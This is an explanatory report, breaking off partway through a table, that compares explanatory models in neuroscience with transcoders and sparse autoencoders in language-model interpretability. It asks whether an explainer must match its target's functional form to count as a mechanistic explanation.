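# Should an explanatory model share the functional form of the network it explains?

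## What explanatory models are and what functional form means

An explanatory model of a neural network is a second model, simpler or easier to read, that researchers fit to the network to understand it. Neuroscientists have fitted such models to recordings of brain cells for decades. Researchers in AI interpretability, who study what goes on inside trained AI models, fit them to the internal activity of language models. The explanatory model rarely uses the same kind of equation as the network it describes, and people in both fields disagree about how much that matters.

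A typical case comes from Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google publishes. Gemma models are transformers, like nearly all large language models. They turn each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector, which a stack of layers then revises. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. With the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), Google released transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A transcoder is a separate network that predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It is much wider than the layer, but only a few of its units are active at once.

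Suppose one of these transcoders predicts its layer's output almost perfectly on text it wasn't trained on. Suppose too that its units are easy to label, and that one of them responds to Polish surnames, like a unit that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The good predictions establish only that the transcoder and the layer give nearly the same outputs on that kind of text. The layer may compute its outputs by other steps, without detecting Polish surnames.

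In this report, the *target* is the network under study, whether a brain circuit or an artificial network, and the *explainer* is the model that researchers fit to it. A model's *functional form* is the kind of equation it computes, which includes its nonlinearity, its wiring and depth, and the constraints on its variables, but not the particular numbers in the equation. So y = 2x has the same functional form as y = 5x, but not as y = x². Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, where a model describes the functional form and a method finds the parameters that fit best.

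### The encoding model of a neuron

An encoding model predicts neural responses from a stimulus or from features of it. In the plainest version, which Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) set out in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, the predicted activity is a weighted sum of the features. A weighted sum can go below zero, though, and a firing rate cannot. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model therefore passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Williamson, Sahani and Pillow (2015), in *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction*, describe the version with random spikes as a cascade of filter, nonlinearity and spiking:

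$$z = k \cdot s = k_1 s_1 + \dots + k_D s_D, \qquad \lambda = f(z), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda \Delta)$$

The vector *s* holds the recent stimulus. For a sound with 64 frequency channels and a memory of ten time steps, it has *D* = 640 entries. The filter *k* gives each entry a weight, and the sum *z* measures how strongly the stimulus matches the filter's pattern. The function *f* converts *z* into a spike rate λ, which is never negative. Δ is the length of a short time bin, and *r* is the number of spikes in that bin, a random count whose average is λΔ. (A neuron sensitive to several patterns needs several filters, and *f* then takes several inputs.)

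No term in these equations represents a synapse or an ion channel. Meyer and colleagues call such models functional, and contrast them with biophysical models, whose equations describe the physical machinery. Some functional models chain several filters and nonlinearities in an order that copies the anatomy of a sensory pathway. Meyer and colleagues still class these as "abstract functional models of computation", because each stage adds up its inputs linearly and the response does not depend on feedback or internal state. In their view, a filter that fits well describes what the neuron is sensitive to but does not explain how the cells upstream produce that sensitivity.

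### The ordinary and the gated MLP layer

With an artificial network the researcher knows the target's equation exactly. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives both of the forms that matter for transformers. The ordinary MLP layer, without bias terms, is

$$y = W_2 \, \text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

Here *x* is a token's activation vector and *y* is the layer's output. Each row of the matrix *W*₁ is the filter of one hidden unit, or neuron. ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Many models instead use GELU, a similar but smooth function. The matrix *W*₂ combines the neurons' activations into the output. A single neuron in this layer applies a filter and then a nonlinearity, so it has the same form as an LN model without the random spikes.

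The gated layer has a third matrix, and it multiplies:

$$y = W_{\text{down}} \left( \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x \right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries of two vectors multiply each other. When φ is GELU, the layer is a GEGLU layer. When φ is Swish, the function *z*/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), it is a SwiGLU layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write a single gated neuron as

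$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\, u_i$$

where *gᵢ* is the neuron's gate filter applied to *x* and *uᵢ* is its "up" filter applied to *x*. If *gᵢ* is large and positive, φ(*gᵢ*) is close to *gᵢ*, so the activation is close to the plain product *gᵢuᵢ*. Doubling the input then roughly quadruples the activation of a gated neuron, whereas it only doubles that of a ReLU neuron. A gated neuron can also have a large negative activation, which a ReLU neuron never has.

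Shazeer did not explain why gating helps, crediting "divine benevolence" instead, but its use spread. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all use the gated activation SwiGLU, so many of the layers that interpretability researchers now want to explain are gated.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers fit a second model even when they know the network's equation and all its weights, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them are present at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods that try to undo superposition under the name sparse dictionary learning. These methods all replace the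 neurons with a larger set of units, called features, most of which are zero on any one input.

The most common of them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in two steps:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector *a* holds the feature activations, and the two vectors *b* are constant offsets. Each row of *W*_enc is a feature's encoder vector, the direction in *x* that turns the feature on. Each column of *W*_dec is a feature's decoder vector, which the SAE scales by the activation and adds to the output x̂. This output is an approximate reconstruction of *x*. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which drives most of them to zero. Some SAEs instead drop the penalty and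 keep only the *k* largest activations. The explainer's L0 is the number of features active at once.

A transcoder has the same two equations with a different goal. Its output ŷ should match what the MLP layer produces from *x*, and so Dunefsky and colleagues train it on the loss

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, and β sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Transcoders can be very wide. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which explain layers of the Qwen-3 models, have 163,840 features each.

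A transcoder is thus an ordinary ReLU MLP layer, but wider and sparser than the layer it explains. It has the same nonlinearity as a ReLU target layer, but not as a gated one. As long as the same features stay active, a transcoder's output changes linearly with its input, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski describe transcoders as sparse piecewise linear approximations. A gated layer's output changes nonlinearly over the same inputs.

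The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also changes the wiring. In a transformer every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. Let *x*^ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the CLT by

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

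JumpReLU outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold and then returns the input unchanged. The new part is the sum, which predicts layer 10's output by adding up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. A feature at layer 3, for example, has separate decoder vectors for layer 3 and each later layer. In the target, layer 10 computes its output from *x*¹⁰ alone. Ameisen and colleagues accept this difference because a language model often repeats or amplifies the same signal over many layers, and a CLT can represent the whole chain with one feature. They also acknowledge that the difference gives the CLT a different causal structure from the target.

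### From transcoders to a replacement model

The attraction of transcoders lies in what happens when they stand in for every MLP layer at once. Because layers add to the residual stream, the effect of an early feature on a later one through that stream is a simple product. Take feature *i* with activation *aᵢ* and decoder vector *dᵢ*, and a later feature *j* with encoder vector *eⱼ*. Feature *i* contributes

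$$a_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature *j*. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the dot product is the same for every text, while the activation varies with the text. Between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer there is no such constant, since the route runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. With a CLT, *dᵢ* becomes the sum of the decoder vectors that feature *i* contributes between the two layers.

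A *replacement model* is the target with some components swapped for explainers. Ameisen and colleagues replace all MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions and leave attention as it is. Small prediction errors then feed into later layers and grow, so to study one prompt they make a *local* replacement model with three more changes. They run the original model on the prompt and use the values from that run to fix both the attention patterns (which token draws on which) and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activation vectors. They also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant, at every layer and token.

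On that one prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Its only nonlinearity is the threshold in each feature, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues draw those contributions as edges in an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the starting vectors of the tokens, the leftover errors and the scores of possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps those that most affect the output, and researchers read the circuit that remains. Other papers build similar explainers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders that each serve a single layer, and *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces the 32 MLPs of an image generator with 32 transcoders.

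The match is exact by construction, because the error terms supply whatever the CLT gets wrong. A poor CLT would match just as exactly, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the circuit is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They check their graphs separately by perturbing features in the original model. They also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

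### Predictive, representational and mechanistic claims

Researchers use an explainer to make three kinds of claim. A *predictive* claim is about what the target will output. For the Gemma transcoder, it would be that the layer produces approximately this vector when given this input. The natural test is to check the explainer's predictions on data that wasn't used to fit it, and Holdgraf and colleagues treat passing this test as the condition for interpreting an encoding model.

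A *representational* claim is about what information the target's activity carries. In an example from Holdgraf and colleagues, one can predict activity in the secondary auditory areas from either the words in a recording or its sound frequencies. If words predict it better, that supports the hypothesis that these areas represent words, but it doesn't show how the brain gets from sound to words. In the Gemma case, the representational claim is that the activation vector carries the information that the current token belongs to a Polish surname.

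A *mechanistic* claim is about the steps a network takes. For example, one might claim that the layer detects Polish surnames along a certain direction and then adds a certain vector to the residual stream. An explainer is *mechanistically faithful* if it matches the target's outputs and its steps correspond to steps the target takes. People disagree about how close this correspondence must be. Philosophers of neuroscience have a strict version of the requirement, called 3M (model-to-mechanism-mapping).

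When researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders, they also moved from representational claims towards mechanistic ones, a change few people remarked on at first. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, pointed this out in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), and admitted he had underappreciated the change at the time. An SAE offers a set of directions for describing an activation vector. Awkward directions may make the model's computation hard to follow, but the description of what the vector contains can still be accurate. A transcoder's weights serve as an account of what causes what. If the transcoder reaches the right output by a different route from the model's, that account is false, even if all its features are readable and its error is low. The transcoder may then fail on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones a safety researcher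 cares about.

Olah also argues that the divergence should be limited. There are many ways to sort a list, but two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step are probably the same program. Transcoders are similarly constrained, because each must reproduce the true output of its own layer. This argument is persuasive for a deep network as a whole, but a transcoder can still compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself, as happens in Olah's small experiment with the absolute-value function.

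Sharkey and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole family. In their view, sparse dictionary learning decomposes a mechanism's input and output activations, "but not the mechanisms themselves". This is compatible with what Olah says. A transcoder is a candidate for the layer's computation, but its loss uses the layer's inputs and outputs and not the layer's weights, so training does not directly favour the layer's own computation over another that fits. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function.

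### The Jacobian

A tiny example shows how that can happen, and introduces a tool for detecting it. Take a target with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1 x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + x_2$$

Suppose that in all the training data *x*₁ is positive and *x*₂ happens to equal 3. An explainer made of two ReLU units then fits with no error whatever:

$$\hat{y}_1 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

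At the input (2, 3), the target and the explainer both output (6, 5). But the explainer's first output doesn't depend on *x*₂, so when *x*₂ increases from 3 to 5, that output stays at 6 while the target's first output rises to 10.

The *Jacobian* exposes the difference without leaving the training data. It is the table of slopes that says how much each output changes when each input is nudged, with one row per output and one column per input. At (2, 3) the tables are

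$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{explainer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the top row means that a small increase in *x*₂ raises the target's first output by twice that amount. The same slope is 0 for the explainer. The target's table also changes from point to point (at (1, 3) its top row is 3 and 1), while the explainer's stays fixed as long as both units are active.

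Olah gives a deeper reason to look for a mechanism in slopes rather than weights. Different weights can compute the same function, since one can reorder the neurons of a ReLU layer, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the layer's output. These changes don't affect the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. A transcoder's Jacobian is the same kind of sum, with one term for each active feature.

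Shabalin and Piotrowski compare two Jacobians with a single score, *Jacobian alignment*. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two Jacobians' sizes (a Jacobian's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Jacobians that are equal up to a positive scale factor score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The example scores 11/√165, or about 0.86, which looks high for an explainer that has missed one of the two inputs to a product. A perfect score may also be the wrong goal. Olah expects superposition to add small slopes from other concepts to the target's Jacobian, and sees no need for an explainer to copy them.

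### Where the forms can differ

The table compares one unit from each model. In the transcoder rows, *e* is a feature's encoder vector and *b* is its offset.

| Model | Activation of one unit | What the unit contributes to | Limit on how many units are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN encoding model | $f(k \cdot s)$ | the neuron's spike rate | none |
| Ordinary MLP layer | $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ | the output of its own layer | none |
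| Gated MLP layer | $\phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$ | the output of its own layer | none |
| SAE | $\text{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b)$ | a copy of its own input | few at once |
| Transcoder | $\text{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b)$ | a prediction of its own layer's output | few at once |
| CLT | $\text{JumpReLU}(e \cdot x)$ | predictions for its own and all later layers | few at once |

An explainer can differ from its target in *nonlinearity*, for example when a ReLU transcoder replaces a gated layer that multiplies. It can differ in *wiring and depth*. A CLT feature reaches layers that no single MLP neuron writes to directly, and an LN model compresses several stages of cells into one filter and one curve. It can also differ in *sparsity*, when training forces the explainer to use few units at a time but doesn't force the target to. These differences can occur independently. A transcoder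 for an ordinary ReLU layer has the same nonlinearity and wiring as the layer, but its sparsity alone may still make it inaccurate.

Anyone who compares an explainer with a target must also choose how the parts of one map onto the parts of the other, and this choice is independent of the form of either. A transcoder's output has to equal the layer's output number by number, so the two can be compared directly, but the transcoder's features need a mapping. A researcher may require each feature to match one neuron, or allow it to match a weighted mixture of hundreds. In the kind of encoding model that Holdgraf and colleagues describe, the researcher picks the stimulus features in advance and fits the weights that link them to the brain signal, so the mapping is itself a small model with its own parameters. The more freedom the mapping has, the more easily an explainer with the wrong mechanism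 will appear to agree with the target.

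## The argument over whether a model must match the mechanism

Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for about two decades over when a model that predicts a neural system's activity also explains how the system works. Some hold that a model explains only if its parts correspond to real parts of the system, while others hold that a model can explain precisely because it leaves those parts out. The debate is about brains, but transcoders raise the same problem. We can compare the positions using the earlier example of the accurate transcoder with a Polish-surname feature, if we suppose that its target is a gated MLP layer in which no single neuron responds to such surnames.

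### Prediction and explanation

Ptolemy's astronomy predicts where the planets will appear, but nobody believes that its circles moving on circles explain why the planets move. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls such a model phenomenal, meaning that it gives the right output for each input without describing the mechanism that connects them. Craver argues that more accurate predictions would not make the model an explanation, and that a rough sketch of the right mechanism can explain something that a model with an excellent fit does not.

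Someone might insist that Ptolemy's model does explain the planets' motion, and Craver admits that more historical examples wouldn't settle the matter. He argues on practical grounds that an explanation lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. A phenomenal model summarises how inputs relate to outputs, but someone who knows the mechanism can also work out when that pattern will break down.

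A model can describe a mechanism that would produce the right behaviour but isn't the one the system uses. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a model how-possibly if it describes parts that could produce the behaviour but there is no good evidence that those parts exist. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit the known constraints to varying degrees.

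His main example is one of the most celebrated equations in neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the action potential, the brief voltage spike with which neurons signal, as a sum of currents across the cell membrane:

$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the potassium, sodium and leakage currents. *V* is the voltage relative to rest, and each *G* is a maximum conductance. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. For the sodium term, Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively pictured sodium passing only when three "activation" particles are in place and no inactivating particle blocks the way. Each activation particle is in place with probability *m*, and the way is unblocked with probability *h*. If *m*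 is 0.5 and *h* is 0.8, the sodium conductance is 0.5³ × 0.8 = 0.1 of its maximum.

The equation reproduces the spike's shape, threshold and speed. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was no evidence for the particles, and that "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the data equally well. Craver agrees, arguing that the equations for *n*, *m* and *h* only describe the spike and that the particles are at most a sketch of how the mechanism could possibly work. The explanation came later, when Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others worked out the ion channels, the proteins that open and close to let sodium and potassium through. Some features of the equations turned out to match features of the channels, but Craver calls this fortuitous. Hodgkin and Huxley had part of the functional form right, but they could not have known this from how well the equations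 fit the data.

Craver also lists signs that a posited part is real. It has a stable set of properties, and researchers can detect it with several independent techniques and use it to change other parts. It exists under the relevant conditions, not only in contrived experiments, and changing it changes the behaviour they want to explain.

The Polish-surname feature meets some of these criteria. Researchers can add its decoder vector to the residual stream and watch the language model's output change. That would show that later layers respond to the vector, but not that this layer produces the vector by detecting surnames. Finding the same feature in a second transcoder wouldn't help much, because a transcoder with the same loss and ReLU is hardly an independent technique. On Craver's account, the transcoder is a good phenomenal model of the layer and a how-possibly model of the steps inside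 it.

### The 3M requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this view into a requirement, model-to-mechanism mapping (3M), for mathematical models. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. On their account, a model that doesn't satisfy 3M describes the phenomenon without explaining it, however well it fits the data.

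It is less clear how many of the variables must correspond. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, notes that readers can reasonably take the joint paper to require all of them, which would exclude a model with even one dummy variable. Kaplan (2011), writing alone in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, requires only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable part and at least one dependency to a causal relation. He presents 3M as an ideal to work towards, and holds that a model generally explains better as it gains accurate and relevant detail.

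The transcoder fails on the strict reading and passes on the other. It fails because its many thousands of features don't correspond one to one to the layer's neurons, and because each feature is a ReLU of a weighted sum of the layer's input, which a gated neuron is not. Each feature may correspond to a pattern spread over many neurons, but someone would have to show that the pattern acts as a unit inside the layer, and a low training loss is not evidence of that.

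The transcoder easily passes on the loose reading of 3M, because its input and output variables are the layer's own input and output, and the layer's input does cause its output. But any other curve fitted to the same data would pass too. Craver would rightly object that an input-output link is exactly what a phenomenal model provides. To distinguish an explanation from a fit, 3M must include a requirement about what lies between input and output.

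### Models that explain by leaving the mechanism out

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some models explain even though they fail 3M. She starts with a firing pattern that Hodgkin described in 1948. As an experimenter injects increasing current into what he called class I neurons, they begin to fire at a very low rate, which then rises smoothly. Such neurons occur in crustaceans and rats and make up most of the mammalian cortex, but their machinery varies greatly, with over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone. Why, then, do they all fire in the same way?

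Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the crucial step in 1986. When a class I neuron passes from rest to repeated firing, its dynamics always go through the same kind of transition. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a change of variables turns every model with that transition into one canonical equation:

$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\, r$$

The angle *θ* is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and *r* represents the input current. If *r* is negative, *θ* settles at a resting point, but if *r* is positive, *θ* keeps going round, producing one spike per lap. Integrating the equation gives a lap time of π/√*r* in the model's units, so the firing rate is √*r*/π. The rate starts at zero and rises smoothly with the current, as it does in the recordings.

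No term in the equation stands for a channel or an ion. *θ* describes the behaviour of the whole cell, and *r* is an input from outside it. The model therefore fails 3M, and adding detail about any one neuron's channels would only make it less general. Ross concedes that the equation alone could pass for a description. In her view, the explanation also includes the mathematics that shows why the neurons behave alike despite their differences. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls this a minimal-model explanation. It explains why many different systems behave alike, whereas a mechanism explains why a particular system behaves as it does.

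Chirimuuta makes a related argument about canonical neural computations, which are operations that many circuits perform using different mechanisms. In normalisation, for example, a circuit divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group of neurons. Several biophysical mechanisms can do this, so the details of any one of them explain little about why the operation is so common. To explain that, one needs to know what the operation is useful for, such as coding information efficiently.

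Chirimuuta argues similarly about the Gabor model of the primary visual cortex (V1), which describes the pattern that best drives a neuron as a striped patch that fades towards its edges. Kaplan regards such models as merely phenomenal, meaning that they describe a phenomenon without explaining it. Chirimuuta replies that researchers can use the Gabor model to predict what would happen if things were different, which mechanists prize in a model, even though it does not map onto any mechanism.

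These cases are good evidence that not all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, but they do little to justify using a transcoder to explain a network. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how one particular network computes something, and Ross accepts mechanistic answers to that kind of question. A transcoder is hardly minimal, since it has more units than the layer it replaces. It also has no counterpart to Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem, so its users can't say which differences between transcoder and layer are harmless. Finding the same surname circuit in transcoders for ten unrelated language models would be a start, but researchers would still need to explain why the ten networks had to agree, and to rule out that the transcoders agreed only because they were all trained the same way.

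### What, how and why

Part of the disagreement goes away if people say what they are using a model for. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts models by the problem they solve. A descriptive model summarises what happens, a mechanistic model shows how it arises from interacting parts, and a normative model explains why it happens by reference to a goal. The Gabor patch, for example, is a descriptive model of the tuning of V1 neurons. A mechanistic model derives that tuning from how signals from the thalamus converge on the neuron. A normative model derives it from the goal of representing images accurately with few spikes.

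Each kind of model has its own standard of success. A descriptive model should summarise the data compactly and accurately. A mechanistic model should also predict what happens when someone manipulates a part, including in conditions outside the data used to calibrate it. A normative model can be informative even when its predictions are wrong. A. David Redish and colleagues found that foraging rodents stayed at reward sites longer than reward-maximising animals would, which suggested a hidden penalty resembling regret.

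The same equations can be mechanistic in one use and descriptive in another. Levenstein and colleagues class the Hodgkin-Huxley model as mechanistic when it is used to explain how changing conductances produce a spike, but they note that Hodgkin and Huxley offered it as an empirical description of the conductances. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Craver, who objects mainly to how the model treats the conductances.

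A transcoder that predicts accurately with few active features is a successful descriptive model. A researcher who traces a circuit through those features uses it as a mechanistic model, and low error on ordinary text is then no longer enough. The sparsity penalty is a goal that researchers set for the transcoder. The language model was trained toward a different goal, so the penalty is not a normative hypothesis about the layer.

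### 3M++ and the choice of level

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) keep the demand for a mapping but apply it to a simplified description of the target. They developed this version, which they call 3M++, to defend deep networks as models of vision.

A modeller starts by choosing a capacity to explain, such as recognising objects, and drops every detail that makes no difference to it. A drug that affects a brain won't affect an artificial network, but this matters only to someone who wants to explain the drug's effects. The more finely the modeller defines the capacity, the fewer details they can drop. For example, a model of average accuracy over many images can omit more than a model of the exact errors people make on each image.

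A model that omits detail must still run. It has to take the same kind of input as the real system, which for vision means something like pixels, and produce the behaviour on new examples. Cao and Yamins call this a predictively adequate runnable abstraction. They require new examples because a model could otherwise merely describe the existing data. The requirement to run also limits how much detail a model can omit. A diagram with one box for each brain area leaves out the many different units within an area, and it almost certainly couldn't recognise anything. A model that starts with the correct category labels isn't runnable either, because it doesn't compute the categories from pixels.

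The model's parts must then map onto the target's parts, described at the same level. Cao and Yamins allow only the kind of mapping that researchers need to match one animal's neurons to another's. Causal abstraction, a related idea from computer science, tests such a mapping by intervening on both systems. The model's successive stages must also predict the activity of the corresponding stages in the target.

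This means that anyone asking whether explainer and target have the same functional form also has to say at which level of detail. A living neuron and a unit in a computer program are physically nothing alike, but at the level of spike rates, many visual neurons behave roughly like linear-nonlinear units, as do the units of an artificial network. If physiologists established a better equation for single neurons, Cao and Yamins would replace the linear-nonlinear one with it and keep their criteria.

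The choice of a model's level of description has been compared to describing a computer chip. The chip follows Boolean logic as long as its clock runs at a safe speed. If the clock runs too fast, the chip's complicated analogue voltages start to matter and the logical description may fail. So a description can have the right form at its own level and still hold only under certain conditions.

A model can run and predict well but still fail 3M++. One research group trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the responses of a detailed biophysical simulation of a single cortical neuron, and it performed well on held-out data. Cao and Yamins reject it as a mechanistic model because its seven layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, and its units don't correspond to molecules or groups of molecules. One could merge the layers into a single box that matches the whole cell, but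 the resulting model couldn't be run.

The transcoder is in a similar position. It was fitted to the inputs and outputs of a single layer, and its internal units have no established counterparts in that layer. It therefore fails 3M++ as an account of the layer unless someone can map its features onto something inside it, as researchers have tried to do with the hidden units of networks fitted to the retina.

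The verdict can change if the target is the whole language model and each layer counts as one part. The transcoder's input and output then match those of the layer it replaces, and the model still runs. Researchers can test on new prompts whether it still completes a sentence about a Polish composer correctly. The transcoder may well pass at this level. But researchers build transcoders to trace circuits between individual features, which lie below the level of whole layers.

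### Do deep networks explain the visual system?

The main supporting example for 3M++ is the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex and supports object recognition. Researchers trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used weighted sums of the networks' unit activations to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Late layers predicted IT best, intermediate layers predicted V4 best, and early layers best matched the early visual areas.

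According to Cao and Yamins, the late layers of these networks accounted for about half the variance in IT responses, and more after allowing for how imperfectly one monkey's neurons predict another's. The late layers also did better than models with perfect knowledge of each object's category. Cao and Yamins conclude that the networks are reasonably good mechanistic models at the level of spike rates. They accept that the models are incomplete and think better ones will probably need feedback connections.

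Critics have questioned both the match and its significance. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, reviews the dispute. It cites 2022 work by Bowers and colleagues, who used the networks' reliance on texture as evidence that the networks don't categorise objects as people do.

Sexton and Love ran a more direct test. They mapped recorded brain activity onto the activations of a deep network and checked how well the network then categorised. Even activity from earlier brain areas supported the network's normal performance only when it was fed into a late layer. If the early areas corresponded to the early layers, their activity should have worked in those layers. This counts against a stage-by-stage correspondence between brain and network, although the early layers had predicted activity in the early areas well.

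Colaço and colleagues consider the question badly posed until people say what they want to explain and which features of the model they attribute to the brain. For example, nobody thinks that a network's layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons. A modeller can claim that the stages come in the same order without claiming that the brain lacks feedback or learns by the same rule. On this view, a mismatch is an objection only if it concerns a feature the modeller attributes to the brain.

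The same rule works well for transcoders. The transcoder's lack of a gate is a serious objection to the claim that the layer computes its output through the transcoder's features, but it doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that the layer's activity carries information about surnames.

### Can a false explainer still give understanding?

Some philosophers would defend the transcoder even if its features correspond to nothing in the layer. Colaço and colleagues mention the view that even an inaccurate toy model can explain by giving insight into how a system is organised. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss a well-known example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours, say fewer than a third, are of its own kind. The two kinds end up in separate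 neighbourhoods. The grid doesn't resemble any real city, but the result undermined the belief that residential segregation must come from strong racist preferences or systemic discrimination.

A how-possibly model can thus be evidence against a claim that something is necessary. Suzuki and Sugawara apply this idea to language models as models of human language. If a language model learns complex grammar without built-in grammatical rules, that weakens the claim that learning it requires such rules, even if the model works nothing like a brain. They don't think current language models meet the requirements of 3M++.

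A transcoder with false parts can be useful in the same way. If it predicts well, it shows that a few active features are enough to reproduce the layer's output on ordinary text, which someone might have thought impossible. It can also suggest experiments, since a researcher who sees a surname circuit in the transcoder can look for one in the original layer.

The usual reply is that such understanding doesn't extend to unseen inputs. Schelling's model doesn't identify the causes of segregation in any actual city, so a mayor can't use it to predict what a new housing policy would do there. The earlier explainer for *y*₁ = *x*₁*x*₂ also failed when *x*₂ changed. With a how-possibly explainer, a researcher can only guess what the layer will do on a strange prompt, and then has to check the guess on the layer itself.

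This reply is right about the transcoder but too sweeping as a general rule. Engineers rely on Boolean logic for new programs because they know the clock speed below which it holds. Ermentrout and Kopell's equation gets the details of every neuron wrong, yet it gives firing rates for untested currents, provided the neuron is close to the transition between rest and firing. In both cases people know where the simplification is safe because they have studied what it leaves out. Training a transcoder doesn't establish such limits, but a researcher can use the layer's equation and weights to at least begin to work out how far an input can move before a ReLU stops being a good substitute for a gated neuron.

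## When the explainer has the wrong nonlinearity

Suppose that a unit in the target multiplies its two inputs, so that *y* = *x*₁*x*₂. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a linear model to the unit by least squares. The inputs vary independently around means *m*₁ and *m*₂, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The best weight for *x*₁ is then the covariance of *y* with *x*₁, divided by the variance of *x*₁. That covariance is

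$$E[x_1^2 x_2] - E[x_1 x_2]\,E[x_1] = m_2(\sigma_1^2 + m_1^2) - m_1^2 m_2 = m_2 \sigma_1^2$$

so the weight for *x*₁ is *m*₂. By symmetry the weight for *x*₂ is *m*₁, and the whole fit is

$$\hat{y} = m_2 x_1 + m_1 x_2 - m_1 m_2$$

Both weights are averages of the stimuli, so they change whenever the stimuli do, even though the unit stays the same. The table shows this for inputs with a variance of 1.

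| Means of the inputs | Best linear fit | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $0$ | 0% |
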